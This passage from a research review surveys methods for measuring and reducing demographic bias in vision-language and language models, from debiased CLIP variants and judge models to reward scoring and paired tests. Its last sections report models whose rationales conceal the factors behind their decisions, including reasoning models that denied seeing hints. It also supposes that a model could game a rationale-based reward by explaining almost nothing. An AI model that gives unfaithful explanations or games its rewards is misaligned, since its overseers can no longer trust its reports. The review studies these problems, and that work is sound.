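
### Two debiased versions of CLIP

NH-Fair includes two debiased matching models, but neither uses an adversary. FairerCLIP transforms CLIP's image and text vectors to reduce a statistical measure of their dependence on the sensitive attribute. SFID substitutes other values for the parts of the vectors that reveal the attribute.

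When classifying wavy hair in CelebA, the original CLIP had an accuracy gap of 16.0 points between men and women. FairerCLIP reduced it only to 15.6. SFID reduced it to 13.7, but by levelling down, since accuracy fell by about 1 point for the worse-off group and about 3 points for the other. However, SFID reduced the equalized-odds gap from 16 points to 4. In race classification on FairFace, SFID lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 52.7% and widened the accuracy gap between men and women from 0.3 points to 2.4.

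The ordinary classifier trained on CelebA was more accurate and more even across groups than all three versions of CLIP. It was trained on thousands of labelled examples of wavy and non-wavy hair, while CLIP was not trained for the task. For a developer with a fixed task and enough labels, an ordinary classifier may be a better choice than a debiased VLM.

### Whether larger models are less biased

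Larger models usually perform better. Tan and colleagues compared generative VLMs of different sizes to test whether larger ones are also fairer. The table gives averages over the five non-medical datasets, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Family and size in billions of parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7, 13, 34) | 68.2%, 69.9%, 70.8% | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 points |
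| Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32, 72) | 77.4%, 72.7%, 78.4% | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12, 27) | 67.3%, 73.5%, 75.8% | 10.5, 2.1, 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 (11, 90) | 74.5%, 76.0% | 10.1, 11.1 points |

The largest model in each family was the most accurate, but it had a smaller gap than the smallest model only in Gemma 3. Tan and colleagues recommend trying a different family before a larger model. These gaps are averages, however, and the results varied a lot between datasets. LLaVA's gap rose from 5.9 to 20.8 points on CelebA but fell from 6.6 to 1.8 on FairFace, so CelebA's question about wavy hair accounts for most of the increase in its average.

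*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 matching models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The demographic test was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, scored by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour, usually blond men.

Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that every larger model did better. Most of this apparent benefit must have come from something other than size. Larger models also tend to have more training data and other advantages, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model was better at ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points, but its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was lower in 16 of them, with an average change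 of −0.6 points.

The amount of training data had a somewhat stronger correlation with worst-group accuracy, at 0.57. Sarridis and colleagues also report that carefully filtered data can improve worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points over unfiltered data on UrbanCars, a test in which models classify cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds. Models trained on the same two datasets scored 78.0% and 77.7% on CelebA. Tan and colleagues warn against treating such tests as evidence about fairness, because many methods that improved results on Waterbirds did not improve them for demographic groups.

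### What else changes a bias score

All these comparisons assume that a bias score reflects how a model responds to a person's gender or race. In photographs of everyday scenes, it may also reflect what surrounds the person. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the surroundings reveal about gender in four popular collections. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a photograph, such as "tennis racket" or "skirt", predicted the person's gender with 71% to 81% accuracy. One given the photograph with the person blacked out was 58% to 66% accurate.

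They then measured bias again after blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects in the photographs, blurring the background, shifting the colours or changing the brightness. People could still recognise gender in the altered photographs. For generative VLMs, bias was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered yes to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" For matching models, it was MaxSkew over the first 1,000 results.

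Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score by an average of 20% for LLaVA-OneVision and 17% for one version of CLIP. Slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on one collection by 166%. Changing the brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, usually had a small effect. The changes also affected how models ranked. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased generative model to the second most biased.

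The largest percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because even a slight change to a small score can be a large percentage of it. If men receive "yes" 1 point more often than women, and blurring changes this to 0.7 points less often, the score has changed by 1.7 points, or 170%. Hirota and colleagues excluded only cases in which the original difference was below half a point.

The results also don't show that the original scores were wrong. If a model rates women less favourably because photographs more often show them in kitchens, women still receive worse answers. The results do show that the cause cannot be identified from the score. A debiasing method that removes gender from the vectors might leave the effect of the kitchen setting in place.

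Hirota and colleagues changed gender skew on COCO by 7% to 15% by blacking out a tenth of the objects, which sets a minimum size for a convincing improvement. In Lian and colleagues' experiment, Berg and colleagues' tokens reduced skew on COCO by about 4%. The two experiments measured skew differently, but a 4% improvement is too small to mean much. Results on FairFace are probably more secure, since its cropped faces show little of the surroundings.

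Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes under such alterations. They consider a model with a bias of 0.05 that changes by 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × change)

With α = 1, the models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the formula favours the model they consider less reliable. Its ranking matches their judgement only if α is greater than 2, and there is no obvious way to choose α. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids the problem.

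Researchers can also redesign the question. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the photograph as information about the user instead of asking the model to judge the person in it. On InternVL3-14B, the results were much less sensitive to the background than those from an existing test with open-ended questions.

The wording of a question can greatly change how biased a model appears. When Tan and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B whether a person had wavy hair, the accuracy gap between men and women was 1.8 points. When they told it to "classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy", the gap was 23.6 points. They found most results broadly consistent across wordings, but a study that used only one wording could have ranked this model among either the fairest or the most biased.

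Models can do almost as well on some bias benchmarks without seeing the images. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, ran several benchmarks with and without images. The images raised performance by 60 to 70 points on UTKFace and CelebA, but did not improve it on PATA, Seth and colleagues' collection, because the answer choices revealed too much. This objection does not apply to Seth and colleagues' own skew results, because they ranked photographs against a fixed caption, and the caption alone cannot determine the order.

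### An attempt to reproduce FairCLIP

Independent teams have also retested particular debiasing methods. Lian et al. and Hamidieh et al. each retested the tokens from Berg et al. The most thorough retest was of FairCLIP, a 2024 method that Luo et al. developed for medical images.

FairCLIP has a similar aim but doesn't use an adversary. It fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes, and penalises differences between each group and the whole population in the distribution of scores for matching scans with their notes. The penalty uses the Sinkhorn distance, which measures roughly how much one distribution must shift to become the other. Luo and colleagues reported that this made CLIP fairer and better at detecting glaucoma.

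Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* and found neither benefit. They also found that the published code calculated the penalty differently from the paper and selected the best model using the test data, which tends to inflate results. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the published version of FairCLIP, trained separately for each attribute, after they corrected the model selection.

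| Attribute | AUC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUC, FairCLIP | Parity gap, ordinary fine-tuning | Parity gap, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1% | 66.3% | 8.8 points | 11.8 points |
| Gender | 70.1% | 65.7% | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Ethnicity | 70.1% | 65.3% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Language | 70.1% | 64.2% | 7.4 points | 5.3 points |

FairCLIP detected glaucoma less well in all four cases. Its parity gaps were smaller for ethnicity and language, but over 95% of patients belonged to the largest group for each attribute, so these gaps depend on the few patients in the other groups. The gaps also varied by several points across the three runs.

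Bakker and colleagues then wrote a version that followed the paper's description. For gender, the attribute they used to tune it, this version had an AUC of 70.0% and a parity gap of 1.6 points, about as good as ordinary fine-tuning. For race, its AUC was only 59.5%.

FairCLIP's penalty did reduce the Sinkhorn distance. For Black patients, the average distance was about 12,000 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 after training with FairCLIP. This reduction did not help, probably because the penalty applies to the match between a scan and the patient's own notes, whereas the diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma". Equalising the scores for one set of texts does not necessarily equalise them for another. An adversary that receives scores for only a fixed list of queries has the same weakness.

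## Experiments in which a second model judges the rationale

A judge model reads what a VLM has written, so it needs neither group labels for the training images nor access to the VLM's internal vectors. Developers can therefore use one with a commercial model that they cannot retrain. The effect of the judge's verdict on the people in the photographs depends on what the developers do with it.

### What can follow a verdict

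The simplest response to a flagged decision is to block the answer. This doesn't supply a better decision, so a person or another system has to make one.

Developers can also ask for a new answer. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), a language model reasons about a question, then receives definitions of two faults, repeating a stereotype and using irrelevant information, and uses them to recheck its reasoning and refine its answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a similar design in which a separate critic can write the analysis. The first model receives its earlier decision and the critic's analysis, then decides again. It must reply with its choice alone, so only the decision can change. This design targets biases in models that compare answers, not demographic bias. If developers instead told a VLM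 to rewrite a flagged rationale and keep its answer, only the wording would change, and the evidence of bias would disappear.

If the model answers the same question several times, developers can give more weight to the answers with fairer rationales. This can change the decision only when the answers disagree, because if every answer is "high risk", the weighted result will be "high risk" too.

Finally, developers can use the judge's score as a training reward. In *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025), a VLM writes several answers, a judge scores their accuracy, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A fairness version would need a bias score, such as the one in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), where a judge rates a model's reasoning from 1 (no discernible demographic bias) to 100. That judge gives no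 score when there is too little reasoning to assess, which is sensible for measurement, but in training a model could learn to avoid being scored by explaining almost nothing.

Training changes the model itself, so it could change decisions, wording or both. A reward that depends only on the rationale may teach a model to make the same decisions and explain them more tactfully. To influence decisions directly, the reward would also have to depend on them, for example on whether a decision stays the same when only the person's apparent gender changes.

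### How the Fairness Reward Model works

The most complete experiment on judging rationales for bias is reported in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to score reasoning chains for fairness and used the scores as weights in a vote. A reasoning chain is a rationale divided into steps that end in an answer.

They first generated chains to learn from. The questions came from BBQ, which has about 50,000 questions on 11 kinds of social bias. Many of these give too little information for an answer, which can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. Four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, generated between 32 and 256 chains for each of 4,395 questions. This produced 255,000 steps.

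GPT-4o-mini, a larger commercial model, then labelled each step as biased or unbiased. It was instructed to look for stereotypes, assumptions based on group membership and other preconceptions about a group. It marked 53,500 steps, or 21%, as biased. Its labels matched those of human annotators on only about 75% of a small sample, but they cost far less.

Next, Hall and colleagues trained the scorer, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. For each step z, it produces a score p(z) between 0 and 1, where 1 means fair. If y is 1 for a step labelled unbiased and 0 for a step labelled biased, training minimises

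loss = − sum of [y · ln p(z) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p(z))]

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the label is "unbiased" and 2.30 if it is "biased". Training took about two hours on four GPUs.

To make a new decision, a language model generates 32 chains, and the scorer rates every step. A chain's score, r, is the average of its step scores. In one BBQ example, a chain ended with the conclusion that a line cook was probably lazy. The step with the claim that line cooks are prone to procrastination scored 0.10, but the chain averaged 0.66. Another chain, which ended with the conclusion that there was not enough information, averaged 0.95.

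The last stage turns the scores into weights. The weight of chain k is

w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / sum over all chains j of exp(r_j / τ)

The answer whose chains have the largest total weight wins. The temperature τ controls how much the scores matter. When τ is very large, all chains count equally and the result is an ordinary majority vote. When τ is close to zero, only the chain with the highest score counts.

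In one example from the paper, two chains assessed the same 21-year-old Black defendant, who had no prior charges. One called race a neutral factor, concluded "low risk" and scored 0.931. The other cited reoffending rates among African Americans, concluded "high risk" and scored 0.699. With τ = 0.2, the value that Hall and colleagues used for Llama models, the first chain counts exp(0.232/0.2) = 3.2 times as much as the second. If each of the 32 chains had one of these two scores, eight fair chains would be enough to outweigh 24 biased ones. With τ = 0.01, the value they used for another model, a single fair chain would outweigh the other 31.

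The method leaves the chains as they are, so an auditor can still read the biased ones and see which steps lowered their scores. But the model has to write 32 chains for every decision.

### What weighting the answers achieved

Hall and colleagues tested the scorer on three tasks without retraining it. In COMPAS, the model predicts from a defendant's record whether they will reoffend within two years. In Civil Comments, it decides whether to remove an online comment, and comments are grouped by the religion or sexual orientation they mention. In Bias in Bios, it identifies a person's occupation from a short biography. The experiment used only text, in both training and testing.

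A Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated the chains. The table compares the weighted vote with a majority vote over the same 32 chains, so the scorer is the only difference. The percentage reductions are the paper's own summary figures.

| Task and groups | Effect on fairness | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Gap in false positive rates 25% to 75% smaller | No significant loss |
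| Civil Comments, religion | Equalized-odds gap more than 10 points smaller, from over 60 | About 4 points higher |
| Civil Comments, sexual orientation | Smaller gaps, with reductions of up to 40% on this dataset | About 4 points higher |
| Bias in Bios, gender | Gap in true positive rates over 20% smaller | No significant loss |

The reductions were statistically significant on every task. A majority vote without the scorer sometimes produced larger gaps than a single chain, so sampling more answers does not remove bias by itself. Telling the model to avoid inappropriate influence from race, gender and similar characteristics narrowed some gaps but greatly reduced accuracy.

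Some gaps remain very large. Hall and colleagues add the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, so their equalized-odds gap can reach 200 points. Even on that scale, moderation decisions still differ greatly between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims after the gap falls by a little over 10 points from more than 60.

The results were more mixed when Mistral-7B, a model from a different family, wrote the chains. On COMPAS, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the equalized-odds gap shrank, but the gap in true positive rates was larger than with majority voting. On Bias in Bios, the gender gap fell by about a third, and most of the accuracy gained from repeated sampling remained. These tests used τ = 0.01, which makes the vote depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring chains, so they differ from the Llama tests in more than the choice of model.

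Labelling individual steps seems to matter. A scorer trained on verdicts about whole chains did about as well on COMPAS as the one trained on step labels, but its fairness gaps on Civil Comments were over 10 points larger. When Hall and colleagues trained a whole-chain scorer on BBQ's correct answers instead of GPT-4o-mini's labels, the gaps on COMPAS were larger than with majority voting. A small model prompted to rate steps, without training, was less fair and less accurate than the scorer trained on step labels.

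Gaps can shrink even if the scorer does not remove biased reasoning. In one example from Civil Comments, a chain that recommended removing a comment about white men scored 0.78, and one that recommended keeping it scored 0.94. If chains in favour of removal generally score lower because they discuss race or religion more, weighting makes the system remove fewer comments. True and false positive rates would then fall for every group, which alone could shrink the gaps. Accuracy would also rise if most of the comments were acceptable. The rates for each group would help distinguish this effect from a real reduction in bias.

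Averaging scores over steps is another weakness. In a case that Hall and colleagues present as a failure, two chains both cited a statistic about African American defendants. One reached "low risk" mainly on other grounds, while the other used race in its conclusion and reached "high risk". Their scores were 0.744 and 0.745, so the vote treated them as equally fair. Averaging can also hide a biased step in a long chain. One step at 0.4 and three at 0.9 average 0.78, but one at 0.4 and nine at 0.9 average 0.85.

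GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag steps that invented details to fit a stereotype, apparently because it took the details as given. A VLM can also invent a detail, such as by describing a neutral face as aggressive, and then reason sensibly from it. A scorer that reads only the text, without seeing the photograph, cannot tell that the description is wrong.

### Steering a VLM's words with classifiers

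The closest method for VLMs, Adaptive Logit Adjustment (ALA), checks the text while the model is generating it. ALA uses two outside classifiers to detect a mismatch between the image and the text, then adjusts the probabilities of the next word (Jung, Chai and Wang, 2026, *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*).

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, z, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For gender, ALA's image classifier produces a number s between −1 and 1 that places the person in the photograph on a scale from one gender to the other. A text classifier places the text so far on the same scale, at α. Each token i also has a fixed value βᵢ that says how strongly it points to either gender. ALA changes the logits to

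z′ᵢ = zᵢ − λ(α − s)βᵢ

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. It makes the change only when the model is about to use a token with a β of at least 0.1 in either direction, so most words stay the same.

In an invented example, −1 means female and 1 means male. The photograph shows a woman, with s = −0.8, but the text has drifted to α = 0.6. The model gives "he" a probability of 95% and "she" 5%. If β is 0.9 for "he" and −0.9 for "she", and λ is 2, the logit of "he" falls by 2.52 and that of "she" rises by 2.52, which raises the probability of "she" to 89%.

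ALA can also make the text neutral by pushing α towards zero regardless of what the picture shows. The table compares both versions with the original models and with DeAR, a correction to the image vectors by Seth and colleagues. Pronoun error combines the overall rate of wrong pronouns in descriptions of photographs with the difference in that rate between men and women. The toxicity gap is the average difference between groups in the toxicity of the model's keywords for a person. Lower values are better for both measures.

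| Method | LLaVA-1.5 pronoun error | PaliGemma pronoun error | LLaVA-1.5 toxicity gap | PaliGemma toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.9 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 6.1 |
| DeAR | 8.8 | 5.9 | 0.76 | 5.7 |
| ALA, matching the picture | 6.7 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| ALA, neutral | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.60 | 3.8 |

The improvement for LLaVA is small, and for the version that matches the picture it is well within the margin of error. The neutral version has an advantage on pronouns because the measure counts text without gendered pronouns as correct. The toxicity result is somewhat circular because the classifier ALA uses to steer the model was trained on the same Wikipedia comments as the classifier that measures toxicity.

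These tests measure wording, and a VLM could use the right pronoun for every woman and still recommend fewer of them for a job. Jung and colleagues also tested whether ALA changes a model's answers. They showed LLaVA photographs of doctors and nurses and asked whether each person was a doctor or a nurse. The original model misidentified 94.4% of the female doctors as nurses and 8.5% of the male nurses as doctors. With λ = 2, ALA lowered these error rates to 20.9% and 7.1%, and the overall error rate from 36.0% to 10.6%.

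For this test, the image classifier predicted the person's profession instead of gender. It was a linear classifier that used the VLM's own image vectors, so those vectors must have contained much of the information needed to tell doctors from nurses, and LLaVA's language model was failing to use it. The result is good evidence that intervening on the output can correct a biased answer. However, the method requires a classifier that is already fairly accurate, and a developer who has one could use it directly. Nobody can train such a classifier for a question such as whether a stranger is trustworthy. ALA also doesn't judge rationales, because its classifiers detect words associated with a group or an occupation and cannot assess whether an inference is justified.

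### Prompting a VLM to reason before it answers

Asking a VLM to reason more carefully requires no second model when it makes its decision, although one can help write the questions. In *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine VLMs whether a photograph showed, for example, a skateboarder. They then had GPT-4o break the question into smaller ones, such as whether a skateboard was visible. Each VLM answered the smaller questions first and then the original one.

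The table shows five of the nine models. Recall is the share of people whose occupation the model confirmed, first with the plain question and then with the added reasoning.

| Model | Recall for men, before and after | Recall for women, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.6%, 87.3% | 69.7%, 80.1% | 10.9, 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.2%, 95.5% | 74.1%, 93.6% | 8.1, 1.9 |
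| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.0%, 91.2% | 91.2%, 89.7% | 2.8, 1.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 91.8%, 87.1% | 89.9%, 83.7% | 1.9, 3.3 |
| MiniCPM-V | 85.6%, 89.3% | 83.3%, 85.9% | 2.3, 3.4 |

The gap narrowed in seven of the nine models and widened in two, ShareGPT4V-7B and MiniCPM-V. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it narrowed by levelling down, with recall falling for both men and women.

The large gains are less impressive than they look because Wu and colleagues asked only about each person's actual occupation, so the right answer was always yes. A model that always answered yes would have perfect recall and no gap. The added reasoning led LLaVA-1.5-13B to answer yes more often, but the test did not measure whether it would also confirm occupations that people did not have.

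Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce unfairness, but their published prompts are about visible evidence and do not mention gender, race or fairness. Asking about visible evidence may reduce reliance on stereotypes when the photograph contains the answer, but it does not help with questions that cannot be answered from any photograph.

Prompts that mention bias have had mixed results. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, asking models to explain possible biases before answering reduced both bias and accuracy. Jung and colleagues told models not to include toxicity in their text, and the toxicity gap fell slightly for PaliGemma but rose slightly for LLaVA. They also added the image classifier's guess about gender to the prompt, which raised LLaVA's pronoun error from 6.9 to 12.8. They suggest that models treat even an uncertain guess as fact when the prompt states it, whereas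 ALA makes only a small adjustment when the classifier is unsure.

### An adversary and rationale supervision together

In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) combined adversarial debiasing with rationale regularization in the same training run. They trained a text classifier to label social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts in which people marked the words that justify the label.

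These marked words are what the researchers call a rationale. Their model, based on the language model RoBERTa, does not write an explanation, and no judge model reads one. Instead, the model has three parts on top of a shared encoder. One predicts the label, one predicts which words people marked, and an adversary predicts which of eight groups, such as women or refugees, the post is about. With T as the task loss, R as the loss on the marked words and S as the adversary's loss, the encoder minimises

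T + 0.2R − λS

Fairness here means that the model's explanations are equally good for posts about different groups. The researchers calculated how much each word contributed to the prediction and compared this with the human marks to get a score from 0 to 1. The explanation gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group average scores.

Training on the marked words raised the average explanation score from 0.55 to 0.58 but only reduced the gap from 0.058 to 0.052. The adversary alone raised the score to 0.56 and reduced the gap to 0.036. Combining the two raised the score to 0.59, reduced the gap to 0.030, and increased accuracy from 74.8% to 76.3%.

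The researchers also varied the weight on the adversary to plot fairness against utility. They measured utility by macro-F1, which averages a score combining precision and recall over the three labels. The paper reports this experiment twice, with different results.

| Weight on the adversary, λ | Macro-F1, main text | Macro-F1, appendix | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 0.052 (main text), 0.061 (appendix) |
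| 0.1 | 73.7% | 74.5% | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 73.8% | 72.5% | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 73.4% | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.024 |

The explanation gap falls steadily in both versions, but the effect on the classifier's performance is unclear. An adversary with a weight of up to 0.5 slightly improves the classifier according to the main text, but the same weight lowers its score by 2 points compared with no adversary according to the appendix. The researchers list only one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

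The curve also doesn't show whether the classifier's decisions are fair. An explanation can match the words people marked even when the model is wrong more often about posts that mention one group. Talukdar and colleagues warn that an explanation can agree with human marks without being faithful, that is, without stating what produced the answer.

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that trains a VLM against an adversary and also has a judge screen its rationales. The two methods might complement each other, since a judge could catch some of the bias that remains after adversarial training. They could also interfere, because if the adversary made a VLM stop mentioning gender while leakage still affected its decisions, the judge would have less evidence of bias to find. A proper test would compare the same VLM with neither method, each alone and both together, and evaluate its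 decisions as well as its rationales.

### How much bias a judge can catch

A judge can detect bias only if the rationale contains some trace of it, and how often that happens is a separate question. As an invented example, suppose a VLM makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are biased, and 40 of those have a visible trace in the rationale. The judge flags 80% of the rationales with a trace. It also flags 10% of the rest, whether or not the decision was biased, because it can't tell these apart.

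| Decisions | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, with a visible trace | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Biased, with no visible trace | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Not biased | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 128 | 872 |

The judge catches 32 biased decisions by finding a trace and another 6 by accident. It misses 62 and flags 90 unbiased decisions. Only 38 of the 128 flagged decisions (30%) are biased. Among the decisions that pass, 7.1% are biased, compared with 10% before screening.

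If developers block the flagged answers, 128 people have to wait for another decision, including 90 whose first decision was unbiased. If the VLM answers again instead, and 10% of its new answers are biased, about 13 of the 128 new answers will be biased. Adding the 62 biased answers that the judge missed gives 75, a quarter fewer than without screening. The reduction could be smaller, because a model that gave a biased answer about a photograph may well give another.

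False flags can also create a new inequality. Hall and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes labelled a harmless step as biased just because it named a group. Suppose half of the 900 unbiased decisions concern women, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of those but 5% of the decisions about men. The total is still 90 false flags, but about 68 of them concern women. If a flag means a delay or a refusal, the screening itself treats women worse than men.

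Improving the judge would help less than having more biased decisions leave a trace. Raising the judge's detection rate from 80% to 100% would catch only 8 more of the 100 biased decisions. If 80 of them left a trace instead of 40, the original judge would catch 28 more.

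## Tests of whether rationales reveal bias

How much bias a judge can catch depends largely on how often rationales show signs of it. Several teams have therefore tested whether models' rationales are faithful, meaning that they state what produced the answer. Most tests involving demographic groups use text, so there is less evidence about photographs.

### Changing the person and nothing else

In a paired test, researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ only in the person's group, such as the same résumé with a man's name and with a woman's name. If the decision changes in the same direction across many cases, the group influenced it. The researchers then check whether the rationales give the group as a reason.

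Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. No rationale mentioned gender. One favoured the younger candidate for problem-solving skills and another, after the swap, favoured the older one for her experience, and each sounds reasonable by itself.

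Matton and colleagues based this example on *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated the problem using social-bias questions. Models gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Turpin and colleagues also influenced answers with cues unrelated to people, such as sample questions in which the first option was always correct. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

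A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a changed decision is not always evidence of bias. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that a single run cannot settle whether a rationale is faithful. Suppose that 1,000 pairs produce 100 changed decisions, 70 in favour of women and 30 in favour of men. If random changes favour each gender equally often and bias favours only women, about 60 of the changes are random, and there is no influence of gender for their rationales to mention. Gender did affect the other 40 or so, but a single run does not show which ones they are.

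### Hiring, lending and admissions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

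Karvonen and Marks then searched the rationales of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for references to race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. With zero out of 63, the true rate of acknowledgement could be as high as about 5%, but even at that rate a judge relying on the reasoning would miss nearly all of these cases. The instruction against discrimination may have made the model less likely to mention race, but an employer would probably include such an instruction too.

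The bias also appeared without names. Models favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. A judge could detect this bias only if the rationale mentioned the college and the judge treated the college as a proxy for race.

The rationales did not reveal the bias, but the hidden states contained the demographic information. In four open models, Karvonen and Marks found the directions that separate the groups and moved every hidden state to the midpoint along those directions. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1, while scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Deleting gender directions barely reduced bias in Xiao and colleagues' experiment on VLMs, but they changed only the image vectors, whereas Karvonen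 and Marks edited every layer of the language model.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for unmentioned biases. A language model reads 30 cases, suggests factors that might affect the decision, and writes paired versions of many more cases, with and without each factor. The system reports a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the model making the decisions cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

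The tests covered seven models, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The unmentioned biases shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five models had an unmentioned gender bias and five had an unmentioned racial or ethnic bias. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities. The system also found biases that a judge looking for demographic stereotypes would probably overlook, such as a preference for formally written loan applications.

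One test added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. In one pair, its stated reason for rejecting an applicant was a high debt-to-income ratio. It approved the same applicant with a different religion, and the stated reason was that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

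These results do not show how common openly stated bias is, because the system never tests whether a factor changes decisions if the model often cites that factor in its ordinary responses. GPT-5-mini, which checked for mentions, agreed with human annotators on 84% of 100 samples. It tended to flag mentions where people found none, so the true mention rates may be even lower.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

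*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often biased rationales and biased answers occur together, without changing the social groups in the questions. Five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, answered the BBQ questions on social bias and explained their choices. Llama-3-70B then labelled each explanation as biased or unbiased.

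The researchers tested six automatic ways to reproduce these labels:

- A judge model rated the bias in the explanation from 0 to 5.
- A classifier tried to predict the answer from the explanation, and high confidence in a biased answer counted as bias.
- A similarity measure compared the explanation with the context and answer, and low similarity counted as bias.
- A score designed to detect invented content in summaries checked whether the explanation stayed close to the question.
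- A model trained to recognise logical implication tested, for ambiguous questions, whether the explanation implied a stereotyped answer.
- BRAIN, their own method, compared the model's answer probabilities when it saw the question with its context and when it saw the question with only the explanation. If the two were similar, the explanation supported the answer, and BRAIN classed it as biased if the answer was biased.

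The judge had the highest average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) at 0.84, followed by BRAIN at 0.81. The classifier and the similarity measure scored below 0.5. But the judge's prompt included the correct answer, and BRAIN needs information on whether the answer is biased. A judge that screens real decisions would have neither piece of information.

For their main result, Rajwal and colleagues correlated Llama-3-70B's labels with whether each answer was biased. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. For religion and sexual orientation, most correlations were not statistically significant.

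Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are biased and 200 of their 1,000 explanations are biased. If the correlation between biased answers and biased explanations were 0.56, 130 of the biased answers would have a biased explanation, and a judge that identified biased explanations perfectly would miss the other 70 biased answers. With a correlation of 0.30, it would miss 112.

The real link may be stronger, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes. Errors in the explanations' labels would also tend to weaken the correlation. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the "thoughts" in the title were probably justifications for answers the models had already given. Reasoning written before the answer could reveal more about bias.

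Explanations can also influence answers. When the researchers added a model's own unbiased explanations to the prompt and asked the question again, all five models gave less biased answers. Biased explanations made the answers more biased. These results lend some support to methods that revise a flagged rationale and then ask for a new decision.

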